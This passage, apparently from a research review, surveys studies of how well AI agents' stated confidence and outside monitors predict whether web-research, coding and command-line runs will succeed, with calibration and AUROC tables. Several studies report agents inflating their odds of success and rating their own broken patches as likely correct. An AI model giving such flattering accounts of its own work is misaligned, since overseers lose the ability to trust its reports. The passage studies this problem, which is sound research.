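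*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) reports less favourable results for five models on BFCL and the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The rule for combining step scores often mattered more than which score was used. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the probability of the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all steps and 0.23 when taken from the first step alone. No rule worked well everywhere. Taking the minimum across steps worked well for GPT-4o mini on retail tasks (0.72), but on telecom tasks it tended to rank failures above successes (0.24).

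Bouchard and Chauhan also built several scores modelled on SAUP. Across the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, each of these averaged 0.43 after rounding, slightly worse than guessing, while the probability of the last action alone averaged 0.53. The version closest to SAUP, with weights from a three-state model, beat the unweighted root mean square in 7 of the 15 cases. None of the SAUP-like scores beat the best simple score in any case, but this is a demanding comparison because the researchers identified the best simple score for each case after seeing the results.

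These scores come from adaptations of SAUP, not replications. The recorded runs had no separate reasoning text and no human labels of when the agent was off course, so Bouchard and Chauhan left out the reasoning and fitted the three states without labels. They say their results are not evidence for or against the original method. Ma and colleagues' version of SAUP scored between 0.63 and 0.73 on τ²-bench with three other models, which is another reason not to judge the method by the 0.43 score. The intervals are also wide because the airline set has only 50 tasks. The safer conclusion is that a combining rule that worked on one model and task can rank failed runs above successful ones on another, so anyone using one should first test it on their own runs.

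Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, instead fit the combination to the outcomes of past runs. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried having the model read the transcript up to its final action and estimate whether the whole run had succeeded. Picking the better of two such self-assessments for each model and task gave an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for the best token-probability score. This required one extra model call per run.

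### Asking for the forecast directly

Asking the agent at every step how likely it is to finish the task avoids the need to combine step estimates. A forecast made at step 20 should reflect the first 19 steps, how they depend on each other, and the chance of recovering from mistakes. The agent may not be able to produce such a forecast, but there is a simple way to check whether its forecasts are consistent.

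Take a fixed set of runs and group them by the forecast the agent gave at some checkpoint. If the forecasts are calibrated, the share of successes in each group equals its forecast. Averaging over the groups gives

average of c_t = share of runs that succeed

The right-hand side is the base rate, which doesn't depend on t, so the average forecast must be the same at every checkpoint, apart from sampling noise.

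As information comes in, calibrated forecasts spread out towards 0 and 100%, but their average across all runs stays the same. An agent should become more confident as it works only if the run is going well. In the earlier example of a 100-step task with immediate feedback, the forecast starts at 37%. By the halfway point it has risen to 61% in the 61% of runs without a mistake and fallen to zero in the rest, so the average is 0.61 × 0.61, which is still 37%.

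If an agent's average forecast over the same set of runs climbs steadily from 40% to 70%, its forecasts must be miscalibrated at one or more checkpoints, and probably at most of them. Comparing the averages at two checkpoints is enough to show this. The outcomes of the runs are needed only to find out which checkpoint is wrong. A constant average doesn't prove calibration, because an agent could keep its average constant while giving high forecasts to the runs that fail and low ones to the runs that succeed.

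The average forecast and the success rate it is compared with must cover the same set of runs, even though runs end at different times. If successful runs finish early, most of the runs still going at step 30 will fail, and a calibrated agent's average forecast for them should be low. That average should be compared with the success rate of the runs that reached step 30.

A related problem arises when forecasts are evaluated at a fixed share of each run's final length, which the agent may not know yet. Suppose half of all runs succeed after 10 steps and half fail after 50, and nothing distinguishes them until step 10. The best possible forecast of success is 50% at step 5 and zero at step 25. Those steps are the halfway points of the successful and failed runs, so the average halfway forecast is only 25%, even though half the runs succeed.

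### Stated forecasts compared with the step number

Lin and colleagues asked four models to state, at every step, their confidence in the current action and, separately, the probability that the whole task would succeed. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions, with up to six steps per question, while Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B played ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps per task.

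The study's main measure is trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which is the ordinary ECE of the forecasts from all steps of all runs, pooled together. The signed gap at each stage of the run turned out to be more informative. A positive gap means the agent was overconfident.

| | Runs that succeeded | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
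| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

All four models were overconfident late in the run, and more so than at the start. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts, but the two ALFWorld agents had many long runs.

For Qwen2.5-32B, the pooled TC-ECE of 0.125 does not show that forecasts went from too low early in a run to much too high later. The paper's figures imply that the average forecast fell only from about 49% at the first step to 45% at the sixth, while the success rate was 66% for all runs and 13% for the 15 that reached the sixth step. Relabelling the forecasts to match past outcomes cut the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence essentially unchanged, because it treated a forecast of 45% the same way at every step.

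On ALFWorld, the agents' confidence in single actions was too low at every step number. The gap between this confidence and actual accuracy widened late in the run, when the forecasts for the whole task were far too high. Using one to correct the other would make it less accurate. Action confidence also gave little warning of mistakes. At the first wrong step, it averaged 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama, which was about Llama's usual level.

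Lin and colleagues then compared the stated forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number, estimating the chance of success from how often other runs that reached that step succeeded. The table gives the AUROC over all steps for the three models with complete figures.

| | Stated forecast | Product of action confidences | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
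| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, the small advantage of Qwen2.5-32B's stated forecast over the step number is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number, whose AUROC there was 0.495, but they were much worse calibrated. On ALFWorld, the step number did clearly better than the stated forecasts on discrimination, calibration and Brier score. Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than chance, probably in part because they stayed high in long runs, which mostly failed.

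The step number predicts the outcome well on ALFWorld because successful runs stop early and failing ones continue to the limit. The agent nearly always completed the easiest type of task, which took 16 steps on average, and usually failed the hardest, which took 46. The same pattern helps the product of action confidences, which shrinks with every step and so partly reflects how many steps the agent has taken.

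This makes the baseline a fair test of whether stated forecasts are good enough to trust, but it doesn't show that they contain no information beyond the step number. The comparison pools forecasts from different steps, and a late forecast is more likely to come from a failing run. The baseline gives two runs at step 20 the same chance of success, so it can't help decide which to stop. A stated forecast might still distinguish them, even if it does worse than the baseline when steps are pooled. Testing this requires comparing runs at the same step number, preferably on the same task, as Hathidara does.

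## When confidence stated during a run starts to predict its outcome

Agents that search the web for an answer are fairly good at judging, once they finish, whether they have found it. Halfway through the search, their confidence predicts the outcome only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues showed this by tracking agents' confidence from the first step to the last, on research questions that often take 20 or 30 steps.

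### Confidence over the course of a research run

Li and colleagues tested five models with downloadable weights, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The agents could search Google and open web pages. They worked on 200 questions from BrowseComp, whose answers are deliberately hard to find online, 289 from its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model attempted every question eight times with a limit of 80 tool calls, for a total of almost 26,000 runs.

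The agent gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call, and the researchers also computed four token-probability signals, including perplexity and entropy. They took all runs of at least 11 steps and cut each one at every tenth of its length. At each cut, they tested how well the signals up to that point separated runs that ended in a right answer from those that ended in a wrong one. They measured this separation by AUROC, which they calculated for each of the 15 pairings of model and question set and then averaged.

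At the end of the run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 (range 0.74 to 0.92). It did better than the token-probability signals in nearly every pairing, and on the BrowseComp sets it also did better than agreement between eight runs. But halfway through the run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none had reached 0.70.

Suppose a user treats any confidence below 80% as a warning that the run will fail. Halfway through the run, 68% of the warnings are right, slightly better than the 62% the user would get by flagging runs at random. At the end, 95% of the warnings are right, but they catch only 46% of failures. Raising the cut-off to 90% at that point catches 76% of failures, and 88% of the warnings are still right.

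Processing the early signals further barely helped. Li and colleagues tried six ways to summarise confidence over time. At the halfway point, the best was to take the lowest confidence score so far, which raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.62. They also trained classifiers on all five signals together, but these never beat stated confidence alone.

The scores were also far too high to use as forecasts of success. They averaged 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 halfway and 0.34 at the end, which in each case equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate. That can only happen if confidence was too high in practically every group of scores.

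However, in the main experiment the researchers had asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information. An agent could reasonably answer 77% in a run with a 31% chance of success. The researchers therefore tested one model on the two BrowseComp sets with two other prompts about reaching the correct final answer. Confidence again predicted the outcome weakly early in a run and much better at the end, so the wording of the main prompt probably didn't create the pattern.

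But Li and colleagues' alternative prompts asked for the chance that continuing along the *current* path would lead to the correct answer. An agent with a poor lead and plenty of time to find a better one should give a low number, even if it will probably succeed in the end. The prompts therefore did not ask for a success forecast in Hathidara's sense, which would include the chance of finding a better lead. *DualStake* (2026) instead has a research agent state after each search how certain it is, given all the evidence so far.

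### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In the headmaster example from earlier, the agent first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, then for headmasters whose pupils had won a Nobel Prize, and finally for both clues together, which led it to the answer. Its early scores therefore had little to do with the outcome. An agent can also be very confident in a false lead that it later follows to a wrong answer.

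To count switches, the researchers searched the agents' text for 24 patterns such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of HLE runs. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches each. In 200 hand-labelled runs, nearly every switch this search found was real, but it missed about a quarter of the real switches, so switching is more common than these figures show.

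In the five steps before the last detected switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15. It then rose steadily to between 0.3 and 0.5 by the fifth step after the switch. Hard questions might cause both frequent switching and uninformative confidence, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp within three levels of difficulty.

| Questions, by successes in eight runs | Success rate | Switches per run | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
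|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0 to 2) | 5% | 10.6 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium (3 to 5) | 50% | 7.1 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy (6 to 8) | 91% | 3.2 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Confidence became much more informative after the last switch at every difficulty level, so difficulty doesn't explain the change. But an agent five steps past its last switch is also closer to the end of its run, when confidence predicts the outcome better anyway. Many agents will by then have found a candidate answer and be checking it. The same rise might appear around any late step, whether or not the agent had just changed direction.

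A better test would compare runs at the same distance from the end, with and without a recent switch. Another would examine switches that were followed by further switches. If switching breaks the link between confidence and outcome, confidence should recover less after those than after a final switch. Li and colleagues report neither comparison, so the association they found fits their explanation but doesn't establish it.

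The HLE results are also mild evidence against the theory. Switches were much rarer on HLE than on BrowseComp, yet early confidence was a weak predictor on HLE too. The evidence is only mild because the analysis of early signals left out runs shorter than 11 steps, and the longer HLE runs probably contained more switches.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, offer independent evidence that the choice of direction matters on BrowseComp. They traced about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to exploration errors, made before the agent had found a reliable direction, compared with about 6% on the GAIA research questions. They also compared the search queries from five independent runs of each BrowseComp question. The average overlap fell from 0.53 in the first round of searching to 0.16 in the third, so agents given the same question soon searched in different directions.

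Zhou and colleagues found the highest success rate among runs in which the agent changed direction often and also searched for specific candidates, such as a named person. The success rate was about 25% when agents pursued specific candidates but rarely changed direction, and 26% when they changed direction often without a specific candidate. These are also associations, and questions with easily identified candidates may simply be easier. Still, they are a reason not to treat a change of direction as a warning of failure.

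Early confidence might also predict the outcome poorly because the outcome is still open, even if the agent judges its chances correctly. Suppose that at the halfway point half of all runs have a 40% chance of success and the other half have a 20% chance. A forecast using these exact chances would have an AUROC of only 0.62, because most of what decides the outcome has yet to happen. Shen and colleagues' method of restarting an agent many times from the same point could measure how much is still undecided. Without such a measurement, an AUROC of 0.60 doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from the agent's self-assessment.

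### Command-line tasks

Early confidence was more useful on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in which the agent works by typing commands. Li and colleagues tested three of their five models on it. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence at several points in the run, with the research figures averaged over the three question sets.

| | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
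| GLM-4.7, research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7, command line | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, command line | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, command line | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because commands can have lasting effects, while a fruitless web search changes nothing and can simply be abandoned. A command can create files, alter code or break an installation, and the agent then has to work with the result. Early steps should therefore affect the outcome more, and confidence in them should be more informative. As this explanation predicts, the agents switched less often on Terminal-Bench, with a detected switch in 50% of runs and an average of 2.1 per run.

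The explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of task differ in many other ways, including how easily an agent can recognise a hard one. The description of a programming job may reveal a lot about its difficulty, whereas a BrowseComp question gives little hint of how hard the relevant page is to find. The AUROCs pool runs of different tasks, so an agent would score well just by being less confident on the harder ones.

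The results fit this second explanation fairly well. On the command line, confidence already helped predict the outcome a fifth of the way through a run, and its predictions improved by at most 0.06 between then and the 70% point. If confidence mainly reflected the consequences of earlier actions, we would expect its predictions to improve more as those consequences accumulated. To settle the question, researchers would have to separate a task's difficulty from an attempt's progress, as Hathidara does.

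### Early signals from outside the agent

An outside monitor can detect trouble that isn't reflected in the agent's own confidence. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and look for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. The agent's confidence did better only at the end, with 0.93 against 0.81.

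The monitor's advantage may come partly from measuring progress as a share of the final length. If failing runs tend to be longer, their halfway point comes after more searches, so the monitor has more repeated failures to count. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a different monitor on coding runs. That monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but only 0.57 at a fixed turn where it had seen about as much. The final length alone scored 0.61. Forecasts at fixed step numbers are therefore a fairer test of both monitors and agents' confidence.

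Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, found a similar advantage for observed behaviour when agents operate websites. Their five models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights aren't public. Stated confidence, averaged over the steps so far, had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 to 0.69 for Claude, so its weakness as a predictor during a run isn't limited to open models. A simple statistical model based on 31 features of the agent's behaviour, such as repeated actions, loops and error messages, had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85 across the five models.

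In one run, the agent had to set a due date in January 2030. At step 8 it clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years, and at step 9 it clicked the same button again. The risk estimated from the behavioural features peaked at 82% on the second click, 21 steps before the run reached its limit.

These monitors had an easier job than forecasting the outcome from the start. Pan and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to find, in each failed run, the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and they labelled everything before that point as on track. Their AUROCs therefore measure how well a monitor recognises that a run has already gone wrong. When allowed to stop 5% of successful runs by mistake, their best monitor caught 23 to 24% of failures after the error but before the run ended, while stated confidence caught 7 to 14%.

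*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to predict whether a coding agent would fail, based on the step number and the agent's last three actions and their results. At step 5, the main monitor had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65 on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before training, the same small model did no better than chance on the GPT runs. Large general-purpose models that read the same three steps mostly scored between 0.60 and 0.66 over the whole run. Claude Opus 5 did better, scoring 0.70 and 0.75 on two sets of Claude runs.

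This is a real early signal. The step number alone was no better than guessing in Liang and colleagues' main comparison, which matched runs by their cost so far. But the researchers used only one run per task for each agent, so they could not test whether their monitor was detecting a failing attempt or just a hard task.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* that the opening steps were too noisy to be useful. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor to flag failing runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and allowed no alarms in the first 20 steps. With a target of false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the monitor caught 23 to 35% of failing runs, depending on the agent. A rule based only on the number of steps caught 18 to 35%. For the weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, the two caught the same share, but the monitor raised its alarms earlier.

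One way to avoid the noise is to predict outcomes only for runs where the outcome has become clear. *Divergent Paths* (2026) stopped a run once a trained predictor gave at least a 90% chance of either success or failure. On Tau2-Bench, this stopped 45% of runs, predicted their outcomes correctly 84% of the time, and saved 20% of all steps. On BFCL, the figures were 37%, 90% and 16%. If the stopped runs would otherwise have been of average length, they were stopped slightly past halfway.

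*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results from the start of a run, using simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. In a text-based crafting game, the classifier for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. In a simulated shop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. Signals from observed behaviour became useful only around the third or fourth round. But these were small models on short tasks, and over a third of the runs ended within two rounds, so a forecast after round one gives much less early warning than one at step 5 of a long coding job.

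### Failing runs or hard tasks?

Most of these studies compare runs of different tasks, so their AUROCs could come largely from recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this on large collections of repeated coding runs. In these collections, at least 99.93% of the pairs of runs used to calculate the ordinary AUROC came from different tasks or different models. They therefore also calculated an AUROC using only pairs of a success and a failure by the same model on the same task. The table gives the results for a predictor of failure on about 80,000 runs by three Llama 3 models.

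| What the predictor used | AUROC, all runs pooled | AUROC, same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often the model fails the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Knowing how often the model fails a task gave by far the best pooled score, without any information about the current run. The turns also carried some information about the particular attempt, and later turns carried more. The same-task AUROC rose from 0.51 at turn 1 to 0.60 at turn 10 even when the researchers followed a fixed set of runs, so the increase was not just due to easy runs dropping out. But on 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20.

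Monitors from other research groups did no better on the Qwen3-Coder runs. One called EarlyEval had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had taken a step, when its predictions could only reflect the task. After one step, its same-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52.

Internal activations gave little early warning either. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of two open coding models during the first ten turns, and the same-task AUROC averaged 0.51 for each. For one of the models, they had enough data to rule out a score of about 0.55 or higher. They suggest that successful early predictions from activations, like those of Ruan and colleagues, may reflect task difficulty. Ruan and colleagues tested their classifiers on tasks absent from the training data, but a classifier can learn what hard tasks look like in general. They ran each task four or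 eight times, so their data would allow the same-task comparison. The difference between the two results could also be real, since a small model in a crafting game may misunderstand its task in ways that are obvious from the first round.

Early failures may be easier to spot in weaker agents. In a collection of runs by 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a same-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model, compared with 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures are noisy because the collection has only about 60 usable pairs of runs per model. The Llama models showed the same tendency on far more data, with 0.64 for the smallest and 0.57 for the largest after ten turns. Perhaps weak agents fail by looping or repeating errors, while strong agents' failed runs look much like their successful ones.

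## What coding agents say of their chances before, during and after a task

Software repair is useful for studying agents' forecasts because hidden tests determine whether a patch works. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents about their chances before, during and after 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding changes to real software that average 107 lines of code across four files.

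Each forecast came from a second copy of the coding agent's model, which had read-only access and so couldn't test anything. The table gives its average forecast at each point.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
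| Finished patch, with instructions to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Runs that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The forecasts for finished patches were more than twice the true success rates, and the mistakes were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful runs were below 30%. Always forecasting each model's base rate would have given Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, in the order of the table, compared with 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36 for the reviews of finished patches.

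### Why seeing the patch did not help

Reviewers that saw the finished patch ranked the runs no better than reviewers that saw only the task. The AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. These differences could easily be noise. For GPT, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The AUROC was lower after the work for all three models, but they attempted the same 100 tasks, so the three results aren't independent. It's safer to conclude that reading the patch didn't measurably improve the ranking than that it made the ranking worse.

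Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewing agent from what makes the task hard. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before work began, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success because the patch depended on the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine, which the agent could not look up. The agent that reviewed the finished patch found it plausible and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

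Selection may also contribute, because a coding agent submits a patch once it looks right to the model, and the reviewer here was the same model. The errors left in a submitted patch are therefore likely to be ones the model can't detect by reading it. Research agents' final confidence predicted success far better, with a mean AUROC of 0.85, perhaps because they can check an answer directly against a web page.

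Favouritism towards the model's own work is a less convincing explanation, because both reviewers rated GPT's patches higher. On 25 patches, the GPT reviewer gave GPT's patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while the Gemini reviewer gave them 91% and 72%. Both reviewers were overconfident about both models' patches, but GPT solved more of the tasks, so they may have preferred its patches because they were better.

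How well a model rates a patch seems to depend on whether the patch appears in the conversation as the model's own output. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, GPT-5 wrote patches for SWE-bench problems in one go and then rated them. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation as material from the user, 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the patch in a later turn, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it. Most of the drop came from inflated ratings of broken patches.

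Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers worked in separate conversations, so this bias can't explain their overconfidence. The 0.99 is also hard to reconcile with their 0.51 to 0.58. Patches written in one go probably fail in more obvious ways than patches an agent has worked on for many steps, and the SWE-bench Pro tasks are harder.

### Betting on coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the same optimism on much shorter tasks. The researchers gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a task, then tried to solve it in a separate conversation. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task in its reasoning before giving the estimate.

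Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did, despite a warning in the prompt that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. Most models were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at this, though within the Claude family, each more capable model was less overconfident.

Barkan and colleagues then gave the models a reason to care. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct solution and costing $1 for a wrong one. The model could decline, and it learned the result of every contract it accepted. Half the contracts were for tasks that all the models could solve and half for tasks that none could. If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable tasks and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

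(a − b) / 2

dollars. Accepting everything earns nothing, and perfect foresight earns 50 cents.

Over 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose. Its ability to rank the tasks had not improved, but a higher threshold for accepting was enough to make money from the ability it already had. GPT-4.1 accepted contracts at almost the same rate throughout, and its profit was close to zero. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even when the model was shown a record of failures.

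The models' choices closely matched their stated estimates. Each model accepted a contract when its estimate was above a fairly steady threshold, which was higher than the 50% at which the bet is fair. This is some evidence that the stated estimates inform the models' decisions, although each model gave its estimate and decision in the same short reply, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent.

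### Confidence during the work

In the mid-run reviews by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. The fall was not a useful warning of failure, because the average forecasts for successful and failing runs stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's forecasts dropped more in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points).

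If a forecaster can't tell successes from failures, its forecasts are calibrated only when they equal the base rate. Claude's AUROC was 0.52 both halfway through the run and at the 75% point, so its forecasts should have been close to the base rate of 27% at both points, but they averaged 37% and then 17%. The average must have passed through 27% somewhere in between, though the reviewer had not learned anything at that moment. Its calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.31 at the first checkpoint to 0.19 at the second, while its ranking of the runs got worse.

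Claude's average then jumped from 17% to 61% when the reviewer saw the finished patch. Calibrated forecasts keep roughly the same average over a fixed set of runs, so evidence about how the runs would end can't explain a swing this large. Perhaps the reviewer marked down unfinished work for what was still missing, then approved the patch because nothing obvious was missing any more. Gemini may be an exception to the general pattern. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, though it had only 22 successes.

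When agents report their confidence during a task, it can move in the opposite direction. Barkan and colleagues ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent estimated how likely it was to resolve the issue. The researchers told it in the prompt that they were judging the accuracy of these estimates, not its success at the task. If an agent finished early, they carried its last estimate forward so that every average covered the same set of tasks.

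All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve and more slowly on the tasks they would fail, but it kept rising on the failed tasks until the gap closed.

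Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking tasks by their chance of success as they worked. After submitting, each agent estimated once more whether its edits had resolved the issue. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, this estimate ranked the tasks significantly better than the one after the first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

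The two studies differ in models, tasks and prompts, so the contrast between falling and rising confidence has several possible causes. One is that Barkan and colleagues' agents were rating work that appeared in the conversation as their own, which *Self-Attribution Bias* suggests would inflate their ratings.

### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to look for bugs, overlooked cases and gaps in the finished patch before giving a probability, instead of asking whether the patch was correct. One patch that failed was supposed to make a book catalogue return a new kind of identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line addition that matched similar code nearby, and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch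 25%.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error, bug-hunting review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-hunting review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Drop in forecast, successful runs | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Drop in forecast, failed runs | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

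Calibration error fell by about the same amount for all three models. An overly optimistic reviewer will look better calibrated if it lowers every forecast by 12 points, whether or not it has found any bugs. A reviewer that finds real bugs should lower its forecasts more for the broken patches. The last two rows of the table distinguish these cases.

GPT's confidence dropped by almost the same amount for good and bad patches, so the new prompt didn't make it better at telling them apart. Gemini's and Claude's confidence dropped more for bad patches, and their AUROC rose. This pattern would be expected if the prompt helped them recognize failures, but with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

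If optimism is the only problem, there is a cheaper remedy. Platt scaling replaces each stated forecast s with

1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bs)))

where a and b are numbers fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it brought the calibration error down to 0.01, far below the 0.30 from bug-hunting and without the extra cost of a longer review. With an AUROC of 0.58, however, most of the rescaled forecasts must have ended up near the base rate of 35%, so they don't help much in deciding which patches to trust.

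### Checking finished work with and without tests

Doubts about models' ability to check themselves predate agents. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had more hopeful results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. When they planted errors in the reasoning of open models, the models often noticed and corrected them before finishing the answer. However, the models might never have made those errors themselves, and Tsui's experiments suggested that models find their own mistakes much harder to catch.

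An agent at a command line can check its work by running its program, not just by rereading it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how much this helps. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. In each run, AI judges found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution and recorded whether its next round of checks exposed a fault. The researchers then rebuilt that first complete solution and ran the official tests on it.

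| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solution correct | 12% | 49% | 49% | 32% |
| Wrong solutions that the checks caught | 70% | 50% | 58% | 61% |
| Correct solutions that passed the checks | 93% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Passed solutions that were in fact correct | 30% | 64% | 67% | 52% |
| Caught errors that the agent repaired | 24% | 75% | 71% | 49% |
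| Success at the end of the run | 27% | 79% | 78% | 57% |

The agents checked their work in more than 99% of cases, although nothing in the basic prompt told them to. When a check exposed an error, the solution was really wrong 93% of the time. A pass was much weaker evidence. GPT-5.5 passed 91.5% of its correct solutions but also 50.4% of its wrong ones, and 49.2% of its solutions were correct, so the chance that a passed solution was right is

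(0.915 × 0.492) / (0.915 × 0.492 + 0.504 × 0.508) = 0.64

The share of approved solutions that are correct depends heavily on how often the agent solves tasks correctly. Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did, but only 30% of the solutions it approved were correct, because it had produced so few correct ones.

These checks separate correct solutions from wrong ones better than Kaddour and colleagues' read-only reviews. For a pass-or-fail verdict, the AUROC is the average of the share of correct solutions passed and the share of wrong ones caught. It is about 0.71 for GPT-5.5 and 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.8. But the comparison favors the checks, because a first complete solution may contain crude faults, such as a program that doesn't compile, which the agent would have fixed before anyone reviewed the final version.

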